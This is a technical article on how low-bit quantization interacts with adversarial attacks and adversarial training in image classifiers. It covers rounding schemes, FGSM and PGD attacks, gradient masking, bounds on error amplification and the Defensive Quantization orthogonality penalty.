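# Quantization-aware adversarial training and error amplification in low-precision neural networks

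## Low-precision networks, adversarial attacks and adversarial training

Quantization means storing and computing with a neural network's numbers in a few bits each, instead of the 16 or 32 bits normal in training. Engineers quantize networks to run them on phones, cameras, drones and other hardware with little memory and power. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately altered so that a network misclassifies it but a person hardly notices the change. A quantized network rounds its numbers at successive layers, and an adversarial example works by shifting those same numbers from their usual values. Researchers still dispute whether the rounding reduces this shift or amplifies it.

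Engineers accept rounding errors because lower precision saves memory and computation. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, estimate that going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory needed to store a network's numbers by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for its matrix multiplications by a factor of 16.

### Rounding to a grid

The most common scheme is the uniform quantizer, whose levels are evenly spaced. The designer picks a range, from q_min to q_max, and a bit width b. That gives 2^b levels, and the gap between neighbouring levels is the step size:

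s = (q_max − q_min) / (2^b − 1)

For a range that starts at zero, the quantizer replaces a value x with

Q(x) = s · clamp(round(x / s), 0, 2^b − 1)

Quantization divides a value by the step, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, moves anything beyond either end of the grid back to that end (clipping), and then multiplies by the step. For other ranges, an integer offset shifts the grid so that a true zero still falls exactly on a level.

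The quantized networks in *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) use the activation function ReLU6, which turns negative values into 0 and caps values above 6 at 6. At 3 bits, there are 8 levels, spaced 6/7, or about 0.86, apart. Activations of 0.9 and 1.2 both round to 0.86, so the difference between them disappears. An activation of 1.3 rounds to 1.71, although it is only 0.1 larger than 1.2. At 8 bits, there are 256 levels, spaced 6/255, or about 0.024, apart, and all three values stay almost unchanged.

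Rounding moves a value by at most half a step. Clipping can move it much further, but widening the range to avoid clipping makes the step larger, so the designer has to balance the two errors. At low bit widths, the choice of range can greatly affect accuracy. Nagel and colleagues rounded only the activations of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, to 4 bits. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 69.68% before rounding. Accuracy fell to 18.82% with a range wide enough to cover every value, and to 31.40% with ranges chosen to minimize the mean squared quantization error. Switching the last layer's range to a criterion that protects the largest class scores raised accuracy to 59.07%.

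Weights are the parameters learned in training, and rounding them changes the network once, in the same way for every image. Activations are the values that each layer passes to the next, and they depend on the image. An attacker's change to the image therefore passes through the activation quantizers, which is why Lin and colleagues concentrate on activation quantization. W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

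### Quantizing after training or during it

Post-training quantization (PTQ) chooses ranges for the weights and activations of a finished network, then rounds the values. A few hundred unlabelled images are often used to estimate the activation ranges. Nagel and colleagues found that ResNet-18 lost little accuracy this way, scoring 69.60% at W8A8 and 68.62% at W4A8. But MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, dropped from 71.72% to 0.12% when they simply rounded it to 8 bits, because the weights in different channels varied so much in size that no single range suited them all. Rescaling the channels and absorbing some large biases brought it back to 70.92%. Two studies that both report "8-bit PTQ" may therefore have tested networks that were quantized quite differently.

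PTQ tends to fail when activations use 4 bits or fewer. Quantization-aware training (QAT) does better at these bit widths because it simulates rounding in the forward pass, which lets the weights adapt to it, but it requires labelled data and a proper training run. In the same white paper, QAT kept ResNet-18 above 68% accuracy at W4A4.

There is an obstacle, though. Training adjusts weights by following gradients, and the rounding function is a staircase: its slope is zero on every tread and undefined at every jump. No signal gets back to the weights. The usual way out is the straight-through estimator (STE), which rounds in the forward pass and treats rounding as the identity in the backward pass. The derivative becomes 1 for values inside the range and 0 for values outside it. Lin and colleagues write it in one line:

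y = x + stop_gradient(Q(x) − x)

The value of y is Q(x), but its derivative is that of x, since the software ignores everything inside stop_gradient when it differentiates.

The STE is a crude approximation. *StableQAT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists mismatched gradients and unstable training as common problems at very low bit widths, and proposes a smoother replacement that contains the STE as a special case. However, *GDNSQ* (Salishev and Akhremchik, 2025) reports competitive accuracy down to W1A1 with a version of the STE. Both results concern accuracy on ordinary images, but the STE also matters for attacks, which need gradients too.

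### Adversarial attacks

An attacker looks for a perturbation δ of limited size that makes the network misclassify x + δ. Usually, no pixel may change by more than a budget ε. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, the customary budget is 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, also written 8/255 or 0.031. Some studies limit the Euclidean length of δ instead, so their results are not comparable with those that use a per-pixel limit. Ordinary training gives almost no protection against these attacks. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, attacked a full-precision ResNet-18 that classified 94.46% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its robust accuracy at a budget of 8 was 0%.

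The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. FGSM takes little compute, but it relies on the loss rising linearly over the whole distance.

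Projected gradient descent (PGD) does not rely on that assumption. It starts at a random point within the budget and takes many small signed steps, recomputing the gradient after each one. Whenever a pixel differs from the original by more than ε, PGD moves the image back within the budget. Researchers often restart it from several random points and keep the worst result.

PGD users must choose the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, and poor choices make a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is an ensemble of different attacks that need no such tuning. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly after every attack. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) ran both AutoAttack and PGD on quantized networks in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*.

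FGSM and PGD are normally white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker, who lacks this access, can query the network and observe its outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target. For a quantized target, the obvious substitute is a full-precision network trained on the same data.

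### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimization trains the network by choosing weights that minimize the average loss under these perturbations. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed batch. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 7 PGD steps of size 2 within a perturbation budget of 8.

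The formula has weaker theoretical support than it appears to. Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a descent direction for the outer problem, but it assumes a continuously differentiable loss and an exact maximizer. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that networks with ReLU units satisfy neither condition. They rely instead on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily. Rounding moves a network even further from the theorem's assumptions.

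Adversarial training improves robustness but lowers accuracy on clean images. Their wide residual network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training is also slower, because 7-step PGD adds seven backward passes to every weight update, according to Li and colleagues.

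Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification needs much more capacity than ordinary classification, where capacity means roughly how complicated a function the network can represent. Small networks that learned well on clean images predicted the same class for every input under PGD training. Cutting the bit width presumably reduces capacity too, and Li and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the slight losses they saw at their lowest bit widths in one of their training schemes. However, they did not isolate capacity from the other effects of rounding.

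In quantization-aware adversarial training, L in the formula above is the loss of the quantized network. The attack needs the gradient of L with respect to the image, and the weight update needs the gradient with respect to the weights. Both gradients must pass through the quantizers' rounding, normally using the STE.

### Gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the gradients don't lead to one. The second case is called gradient masking, and it makes a defence look good without making it safer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partially.

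Quantization can make a network appear more robust than it is. If an attacker differentiates the rounding in the activations literally, the gradient is zero. FGSM, which adds ε times the sign of the gradient, then leaves the input unchanged, and the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy. Athalye and colleagues get around such components by running the true network in the forward pass and substituting a differentiable approximation only in the backward pass. When the approximation is the identity, the attacker is using the STE, as in quantization-aware training. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps.

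Lin and colleagues write that using the STE eliminates the problem for quantized networks. That seems too strong. The STE deals with the flat steps of the quantization function, but gradients can also vanish elsewhere in a network, for instance when the output is so confident that changing the image barely changes the loss.

Researchers therefore look for signs of misleading gradients. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so if black-box attacks succeed more often, the white-box gradients are probably misleading. More attack steps should also help until the attack converges, and an iterative attack should never do worse than a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues add that an attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed, that a higher limit should raise the success rate, and that random search should not find adversarial examples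 that gradient attacks miss.

More attack steps should lower a network's accuracy, and white-box attacks should lower it more than black-box attacks. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 fits this pattern. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, but at least 64% under every black-box attack they tried. In networks with binary weights, however, Gupta and Ajanthan found that extra steps did not strengthen the attack, and that adversarial examples generated on a full-precision network lowered accuracy more than white-box PGD did.

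Passing these checks is weaker evidence against gradient masking than failing them is evidence for it. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) uses a counterexample to show that a defence can pass every check even when its apparent robustness comes from masked gradients.

### Rounding the image, and rounding inside the network

Rounding can remove a small adversarial perturbation if the perturbed value rounds to the same level as the clean one. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed applying this to the image itself by reducing its colour depth. Their method scales each pixel value to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 2^i − 1, rounds, and divides by the same number, which leaves i bits per colour channel. They tested 4 bits on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eleven attacks, each starting from 100 images. Accuracy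 on the adversarial images rose from 2.27% to 44.82%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.84% to 93.11%. The benefit varied by attack, and under FGSM accuracy rose only from 15% to 21%.

The attacker in those tests did not know about the rounding. At 4 bits the levels are 17 apart on the 0 to 255 scale, so a pixel exactly on a level can move by 8 and still round back, but a pixel next to a boundary can jump by 17 after a nudge of 1. Xu and colleagues point out this danger for 1-bit rounding, where an attacker could submit a uniformly grey-looking image, with pixels at 0.49 and 0.51, that turns into any chosen black-and-white picture. They therefore advise against using colour-depth reduction alone and recommend it as part of a detector that compares the network's predictions before and after squeezing.

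He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, then tested an attacker who knows that the input will be rounded. After each optimization step, they checked whether the image still fooled the classifier once its colours were reduced to 3 bits, and they restarted from many random points. The attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tried. Rounding raised the average perturbation needed from 0.214 to 0.945 in Euclidean distance, but they judged it still imperceptible.

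Published results disagree on whether rounding inside the network makes it easier or harder to attack. Lin and colleagues found conventionally quantized networks easier to fool than full-precision ones, which they call counter-intuitive for the reason given above. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites work by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks resisted some attacks better than their full-precision counterparts, and Li and colleagues list earlier studies on both sides. One difference from rounding the image is that the budget ε limits the change to a pixel but does not put the same limit on the change to an activation ten layers later. That change depends on how much the layers in between amplify a difference, which the network's Lipschitz constant bounds. A perturbation that began well below the step size may therefore be well above it when it reaches a quantizer.

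## Theory: how rounding and depth can enlarge a small perturbation

### One activation

Suppose an attack shifts an activation by d before it enters a quantizer whose step s is larger than d. The values that round to a given level form a bucket of width s. If the activation starts within d of the edge it is moving towards, it crosses into the next bucket and its rounded value changes by a full step. Otherwise, its rounded value does not change. If the activation is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bucket, it crosses with probability d/s.

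The average shift after rounding is (d/s) · s = d, the same as before. The mean squared shift is (d/s) · s² = d · s, which exceeds d² because s is larger than d. Rounding therefore raises the root-mean-square shift from d to √(d · s).

A 3-bit quantizer on ReLU6 activations has a step of 0.86. A shift of 0.1 crosses a boundary about 12% of the time, and the root-mean-square shift rises to about 0.29. At 8 bits the step is 0.024, so a shift of 0.1 always moves the rounded value by four or five steps, and the root-mean-square shift stays at about 0.10. In general, for a shift d and a step s, the mean squared shift after rounding is d² + f(1 − f)s², where f is the fractional part of d/s. The second term is at most s²/4, so it matters only when the step is large compared with the shift.

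Jacques (2013), in *A Quantized Johnson Lindenstrauss Lemma*, treats the same crossing problem as a form of Buffon's needle, a puzzle about how often a stick thrown on a floor lands across a joint between the boards. He multiplies vectors by a random matrix, adds a random offset to each result and rounds. The offset makes each value's position within its bucket uniformly random. Rounding then largely preserves the sum of absolute differences between two vectors (the L1 distance), but it distorts the Euclidean distance between nearby vectors.

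Whether rounding enlarges a perturbation depends partly on how the perturbation is measured. If each of 1,000 activations in a layer shifts by 0.1, then after 3-bit rounding about 117 of them jump by 0.86 and the rest do not change. The absolute shifts still add up to about 100, but the Euclidean length of the perturbation grows from 3.2 to 9.3.

The next layer computes weighted sums of these activations, which can cancel much of the extra length. Suppose every weight has magnitude 0.03 and the attack has matched the sign of each shift to its weight. The weighted sum then changes by 3 without rounding and by an average of 3 with rounding, with a standard deviation of only 0.26 if the crossings are independent. With ten activations and weights of 0.3, the average change is 0.3 and the standard deviation is again 0.26, so rounding can nearly double the effect or nearly erase it. Tripling the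 Euclidean length is therefore a poor guide to the harm in a wide layer. The tripling is also an average over shifts chosen without regard to the rounding boundaries, whereas a white-box attacker can look for an image that moves many activations across a boundary in the harmful direction.

### When rounding removes the shift

All of this assumes that activations are spread evenly within their buckets. For any distribution, if a share p of the shifted activations cross a boundary, the mean squared shift after rounding is p · s². Rounding reduces the mean squared shift only when p is below (d/s)², which requires activations to largely avoid the boundaries. For a shift d of 0.1 and a step s of 0.86, the threshold is 1.4%, while an even spread gives 12%.

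Activations that ReLU6 has clipped sit at 0 or 6. Both are quantizer levels, half a step (0.43) from the nearest rounding boundary, so an activation that an attack pushes from 0 to 0.1 rounds back to 0, and one that falls from 6 to 5.9 rounds back to 6. Rounding accounts for only part of this stability, because a unit whose input is still negative after the attack would have kept its output at 0 anyway.

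This kind of bunching would also explain why Lin and colleagues found that 3-bit rounding reduced the distance between clean and adversarial activations at small perturbation budgets and increased it at larger ones. An even spread would produce the opposite trend, because the enlargement factor √(s/d) is greatest for the smallest shifts.

One could also place the levels to suit the data. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a way to do this for image pixels. The method picks the most common pixel value as a level, removes all pixels within a distance r of it, and repeats until it has k levels. The resulting levels are far apart, so a small change to a pixel near one of them does not change the rounded value. The method works only if the data cluster around a few values and the classifier stays accurate with only k levels.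 A uniform quantizer instead spaces its levels evenly, regardless of where the activations lie.

### Growth through the layers

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe the Lipschitz constant as a network's worst-case gain. For a function f it is the smallest number K such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. When the double bars mean Euclidean length, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix W: its largest singular value, or the greatest factor by which W can stretch any vector. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its constant is 1.

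For layers applied one after another, the constants multiply:

K(network) ≤ K₁ · K₂ · … · Kₙ

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1.3, a perturbation can grow by a factor of at most 1.3¹⁶, or about 67, over 16 layers. With a constant of 0.9, the bound is 0.19, so the perturbation must shrink.

The true gain may be far below the upper bound of 67. To reach the bound, a perturbation would have to enter every layer along the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4, yet the two together return every input unchanged. Brau and colleagues call the product estimate overly pessimistic for network-wide calculations like this one. An attack searches for strongly amplified directions, so it should come closer to the bound than random noise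 does, but it still has to find a single perturbation that every layer amplifies strongly.

The Lipschitz constant also doesn't account for the size of the signal. Error amplification means growth relative to the signal, so a layer that multiplies both the perturbation and the clean activations by 1.3 doesn't amplify the error. The spectral norm applies to the perturbation's Euclidean length, not to the per-pixel budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of 8/255 to each has a Euclidean length of about 1.7.

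### Adding the quantizer

Strictly, the product bound puts no limit on amplification in a network with quantized activations, because a quantizer is discontinuous and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two values a millionth apart on either side of a rounding boundary round to values a full step apart. As the two values move closer together, the ratio of the output difference to the input difference grows without bound.

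An additive term repairs the bound. Clipping never moves two values further apart, and rounding moves each of them by at most half a step, so

|Q(a) − Q(b)| ≤ |a − b| + s

For n activations, the Euclidean distance after rounding is at most the distance before it plus s√n. Let e₀ be the length of the perturbation to the image, and eₗ the distance between the clean and adversarial activations after the quantizer of layer l. Then

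eₗ ≤ Kₗ · eₗ₋₁ + sₗ√nₗ

Each layer can stretch the difference it receives, and its quantizer can then enlarge the difference in each activation by up to one step. Later layers can stretch that addition as well. If r = s√n is the same in all 16 layers, the recursion gives a final difference of at most 67e₀ + 218r for a gain of 1.3 per layer, e₀ + 16r for a gain of exactly 1, and 0.19e₀ + 8r for a gain of 0.9. Holding every layer's gain to 1 or less, as Lin and colleagues try to do, stops the exponential growth but does not eliminate the rounding term. A finer grid shrinks that term. For a fixed range, r is 36 times smaller at 8 bits than at 3 bits.

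The recursion gives a very loose bound for small perturbations. Two identical images produce identical activations at every layer, but the bound for e₀ = 0 and a gain of 1 is 16r. In a plain feed-forward network, if a quantizer rounds away every shift at one layer, the difference is exactly zero from that layer on.

Jacques obtains a bound of the same form for random projections. Rounding preserves distances up to a multiplicative factor close to 1 and an additive error proportional to the step. If he adds the random offsets and uses L1 distance after rounding, the additive error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of projections averaged. Ordinary quantized networks add no random offsets, so this guarantee does not apply to them, although wide layers may average out some of the error in practice.

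A different kind of theory describes typical behavior. *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks* (Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry, 2019) studies very wide networks with random weights, as they are before training. It tracks the correlation C between the signals that two inputs produce at each layer. If the activation function keeps only the sign of its input and there are no biases, a correlation of C at one layer becomes (2/π) · arcsin(C) at the next. A starting correlation of 0.99 falls to 0.91 after one layer, 0.73 after two and 0.52 after three.

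This happens because the curve is infinitely steep at C = 1, where the inputs are almost identical. Blumenfeld and colleagues show that the slope there is also infinite for a staircase activation with any number of levels. In the sign network, a small angle between two inputs becomes an angle proportional to its square root, the same scaling as the √(d · s) found for one activation. With a smooth activation function, a designer can choose initial weights that keep the slope at exactly 1, but no choice of weights does this for a staircase.

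With more quantization levels, the correlation between two inputs lasts through more layers. For N evenly spaced levels, they estimate that it takes about ½(N + 1)^1.82 layers to decay substantially. Their fuller formula gives roughly 26 layers for 8 levels (3 bits) and 85 for 16 levels (4 bits). Rounding at random instead of to the nearest level shortens this depth. They derived these figures to find how deep a quantized network can be and still train. The figures apply to random weights and ordinary pairs of inputs, and a trained network may have learned to keep its activations away from the rounding boundaries. Still, the calculation does not assume a worst case, and in it rounding also drives nearly identical inputs apart.

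### Separating the attack from the weight error

So far only the activations have been rounded. Rounding the weights changes the network itself, and Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, separate its effect from that of the attack. Let rounding change a linear layer's weights from W to W + ΔW, and let the attack change its input from x to x + Δx. The output then differs from the original Wx by

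WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

They call WΔx the adversarial loss and ΔWx the quantization loss. They drop the cross term ΔWΔx as much smaller than either.

Neglecting the cross term ΔWΔx is reasonable at 8 bits. If the weights follow a normal distribution and the quantizer's range covers three standard deviations on each side, the typical rounding error is about 0.7% of a typical weight. At 3 bits, the bit width on which Song and colleagues concentrate, it is about 25%, and the cross term is no longer negligible next to WΔx. In deep layers, the cross term also becomes comparable with ΔWx if the perturbation has grown to a sizeable fraction of the signal.

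There is a more basic reason to keep it. To find out how much an attack moves the quantized layer, one should compare that layer's output on the two inputs:

(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − (W + ΔW)x = WΔx + ΔWΔx

The quantization loss cancels, so within a single linear layer, weight rounding changes the effect of an attack only through the cross term. The quantization loss may still do harm by bringing the clean image closer to a decision boundary before the attack begins.

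If the attacker picks Δx without knowing the rounding errors, a 25% error increases the gain by only about 3%, because ΔWΔx is mostly at right angles to WΔx. An attacker who knows the rounded weights can look for directions in which the two line up. This can add at most the spectral norm of ΔW times the length of Δx to the length of the output change.

Song and colleagues use this norm of ΔW to indicate error amplification and treat values above 1 as a large loss. The norm measures how much error a layer introduces per unit of input, but the layers downstream determine what happens to that error. The threshold of 1 also seems arbitrary, because rescaling a layer's weights and compensating in the next layer changes the norm without changing the network's output.

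### Summing the rounding errors over layers

Quantizing a network one layer at a time makes it possible to account for the downstream layers. *When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, 2026) defines a series of hybrid networks in which the first l layers have rounded weights and the rest are still in full precision. The difference between the fully quantized network and the original is exactly the sum of the differences between successive hybrids, because the intermediate terms cancel.

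Two successive hybrids differ only in the weights of layer l. The resulting error then passes through layers that are all in full precision, so their Lipschitz constants are finite and the product bound applies. For linear layers followed by ReLU, this gives

‖g_q(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ Σₗ (Kₗ₊₁ · … · Kₙ) · ‖ΔWₗ‖ · Rₗ

where g and g_q are the outputs of the original and quantized networks, and Rₗ is the largest length of the input to layer l. Rounding the activations adds a similar sum, with each quantizer's error in place of ‖ΔWₗ‖ · Rₗ.

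Errors made early pass through the most layers. In the 16-layer example with a gain of 1.3, an error in the first layer's output can grow by a factor of 51, while one in the last layer's output does not grow at all. Each extra bit roughly halves a layer's rounding error, so, other things being equal, the first layer would need nearly 6 more bits than the last to contribute equally to the bound. Since the bound is pessimistic, designers should measure each layer's sensitivity rather than choose bit widths from this calculation.

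The sum compares two networks on the same image, whereas the earlier recursion compares two images in the same network. For the sum to apply to attacks, it must hold for every image within the attacker's budget. If rounding changes each class score by at most η on all of those images, it can reduce the correct class's lead by at most 2η. Formal certificates use margins of this kind.

The experiments in the same work concern algorithmic recourse, which tells someone, such as a rejected loan applicant, what small change would reverse a model's decision. This resembles searching for an adversarial example, except that the user has good reasons for making the change. On a census data set, 4-bit quantization-aware training lowered accuracy only from 85.8% to 85.6%, but 16.3% of the changes computed for the full-precision model no longer had the same result on the quantized model. Rounding had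 evidently shifted the decision boundary near individual inputs while leaving most predictions unchanged.

However, quantization had not made the model's predictions easier to flip. The smallest change that flipped a prediction was about 22% larger on the quantized model. A weaker search could also explain this difference, since gradients through the rounding are only approximate, and small tabular models may not behave like image classifiers. Still, the result suggests that rounding error does not always help the attacker.

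### The effect on the loss

Layer-by-layer bounds multiply many pessimistic factors. Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, avoid this by going straight to the loss L. They treat rounding as a perturbation Δ that changes each weight by at most half a step. For small Δ, the change in the loss is approximately the inner product of Δ with the gradient ∇L. Its largest possible value is

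(s/2) · ‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The loss rises by this much when every weight moves half a step in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the FGSM attack applied to the weights, with s/2 as the budget.

Alizadeh and colleagues therefore penalize the L1 norm of the gradients with respect to both the weights and the activations in the training loss. Because the bound is proportional to s, a smaller gradient helps at every bit width, and the same trained weights can be used at several. The penalty requires an extra round of differentiation, because training must compute the gradient of a gradient.

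They argue that penalizing the gradient's Euclidean norm would not be enough. With n weights, the L1 norm can be √n times as large, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million weights. A small Euclidean norm therefore does little to limit the worst case unless training reduces it to the order of 1/√n, which they found hard to do. The same objection applies to Lipschitz penalties based on the spectral norm.

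The approximation leaves out higher-order terms. The second-order term grows with the square of the quantization step, so it matters most at low bit widths, and it may dominate near the end of training, when the average gradient is small. Computing its worst case exactly is intractable in general. To test the approximation, Alizadeh and colleagues added noise on the scale of 4-bit quantization to all the weights of a ResNet-18 and compared the actual change in its CIFAR-10 loss with the first-order prediction. The two correlated strongly but not perfectly.

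The bound is also much more conservative than rounding requires, because rounding errors usually partly cancel. If they are independent and uniformly distributed, and the gradient's entries are similar in size, the worst case for a million weights is about 1,700 times the typical first-order change. An attacker chooses the signs of a perturbation deliberately, so a worst-case bound suits attacks better than it suits rounding. But the penalty does not include the gradient with respect to the image, and the experiments tested accuracy after quantization, not under attack.

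## Defensive Quantization: measuring amplification and limiting it with a Lipschitz penalty

The claim that low precision amplifies adversarial perturbations comes largely from Lin and colleagues, who presented Defensive Quantization at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019. The term "error amplification" is older. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) traces it to Liao and colleagues, who used it to describe how a small perturbation grows through a network until it changes the prediction. Lin and colleagues added that rounding makes a perturbation grow further once it is large enough. Their defence tries to stop this growth so that perturbations are still small enough for rounding to remove when they reach a quantizer.

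### Accuracy under a one-step attack

Lin and colleagues rounded the activations and kept the weights in full precision. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10: VGG-16, a plain 16-layer network, and a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. They attacked the whole test set using FGSM with a budget of 8.

The full-precision Wide ResNet classified 39.3% of the attacked images correctly. Accuracy fell to 30.2% with 5-bit activations, 19.0% with 4-bit, and 9.0% with 1-bit. VGG-16's accuracy fell more, by 25.3 points at 5 bits.

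The 5-bit result is the clearest evidence that quantization makes the network more vulnerable to attack. The 5-bit Wide ResNet scored 94.7% on clean images, against 94.8% for the full-precision one, so a generally worse classifier doesn't explain the 9.1 points lost under attack. The 1-bit network classified only 42.0% of clean images correctly, so its 9.0% accuracy under attack means little. Adversarial examples made on a separately trained VGG-16 also did more damage to the quantized Wide ResNets than to the full-precision one, so the drop isn't an artifact of the gradients used in the attack.

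However, FGSM is a weak attack. PGD with the same budget reduces the full-precision network's accuracy to 1%, so its 39.3% under FGSM reflects the limits of a one-step attack more than any real robustness. The comparison shows that rounding made these networks easier to fool in one step, but not whether rounding helps a strong attacker at a budget of 8, because the full-precision network has almost no accuracy left to lose. A budget of 2 would have been more informative, since the full-precision network still scored 56% under PGD there, but Lin and colleagues give no such figure for conventionally quantized networks.

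### Measuring the growth

To explain the drop, Lin and colleagues compared the activations A that a clean image produces with the activations A′ that its adversarial version produces. They used the normalized distance

D = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

D therefore measures the error relative to the signal.

Defensive Quantization computed D for 128 random CIFAR-10 test images attacked with budgets from 1 to 8. It used the activations after the first convolutional layer, with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding lowered D for budgets up to about 3 and raised it for larger ones. The paper also measured D at the input of every convolutional layer in VGG-16. D grew with depth, and it grew more in networks with fewer bits.

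Lin and colleagues combine the two findings to argue that the layers enlarge a small perturbation until it passes the crossover point, after which rounding enlarges it further.

The first-layer measurement doesn't quite fit this account. The crossover occurs at an image perturbation budget of 3, and the activations come from the first layer. At the usual budget of 8, 3-bit rounding therefore already increased the error at the first quantizer, so the problem can start without depth, though depth may well make it worse.

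The growth of D with depth is also hard to interpret. Any attack that changes the predicted class must substantially change the activations near the output, so D has to become large at some layer, with or without rounding. Lin and colleagues also tested uniform random noise with a budget of 8, and the full-precision network still reached 91% accuracy. The network evidently amplifies perturbations strongly in some directions and much less in most others. Plotting D for both random noise and attacks at each bit width would have helped separate the effect of rounding from the amplification that attacks produce without it.

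In a different experiment, *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) quantized the intermediate features of adversarially trained Wide ResNets after one stage at a time and found hardly any effect. The network trained with a budget of 8 had 71.8% accuracy without rounding under a transferred PGD attack with a budget of 4. With rounding, accuracy stayed between 71.6% and 71.8%, whichever of the four stages was quantized. But a transferred attack isn't tuned to the rounding boundaries, and rounding at a single stage gives errors little chance to build up. The result still suggests that rounding an activation need not do harm if training has already limited how much perturbations grow.

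### The orthogonality penalty

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, had already worked out most of the method for full-precision networks. They start from a bound on the average loss under attack:

adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + λ · K · ε

Here K is the network's Lipschitz constant, λ is the loss function's Lipschitz constant (at most √2 for the usual cross-entropy loss), and ε is the perturbation budget, all in the same norm. Defensive Quantization is designed to hold every layer's constant at 1 so that K does not grow with depth.

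For a linear layer, this means keeping the largest singular value of the weight matrix W at or below 1. Computing singular values at every training step is expensive. But if the rows of W all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, every singular value equals 1, and departures from that condition are cheap to compute. Lin and colleagues add such a term to the cross-entropy loss:

L = L_CE + (β/2) · Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖²

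The sum runs over the layers, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. For a convolutional layer with c_in input channels, c_out output channels and a k × k window, Defensive Quantization first reshapes the kernel into a matrix with c_out rows and c_in·k² columns.

This formula appears to be wrong, because most of these matrices have more columns than rows. For example, a layer with 160 input channels, 160 output channels and a 3 × 3 window becomes a 160 × 1,440 matrix. WᵀW is then 1,440 × 1,440 but has a rank of at most 160, so it can never equal the identity. The condition for orthonormal rows is instead WWᵀ = I.

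The mistake turns out to be harmless. Let W have m rows and n columns, with m < n, and singular values σ₁ to σₘ. The eigenvalues of WWᵀ are the squares σᵢ². WᵀW has the same eigenvalues plus n − m zeros, and each zero contributes (0 − 1)² = 1 to the penalty. So

‖WWᵀ − I‖² = Σᵢ (σᵢ² − 1)²

‖WᵀW − I‖² = Σᵢ (σᵢ² − 1)² + (n − m)

The two differ by a constant (1,280 in the example), which has zero gradient, so training proceeds exactly as if the formula contained WWᵀ.

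In this form, a singular value of 2 adds 9 to the penalty, while one of 0.5 adds only 0.56. The penalty therefore pushes large singular values down strongly and small ones up towards 1 weakly, although the latter isn't necessary for a layer to be non-expansive.

Cisse and colleagues apply the penalty differently. After each ordinary weight update they make a separate correction:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

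With their β of 0.0003 for CIFAR, one correction moves a singular value of 0.5 to about 0.5001, but the corrections accumulate. Once a singular value is near 1, its distance from 1 halves in about 1,200 steps, or three passes through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, provided the classification loss doesn't counteract the corrections. Lin and colleagues add the penalty to the loss, so the learning rate scales its effect, and values of β from the two papers aren't comparable.

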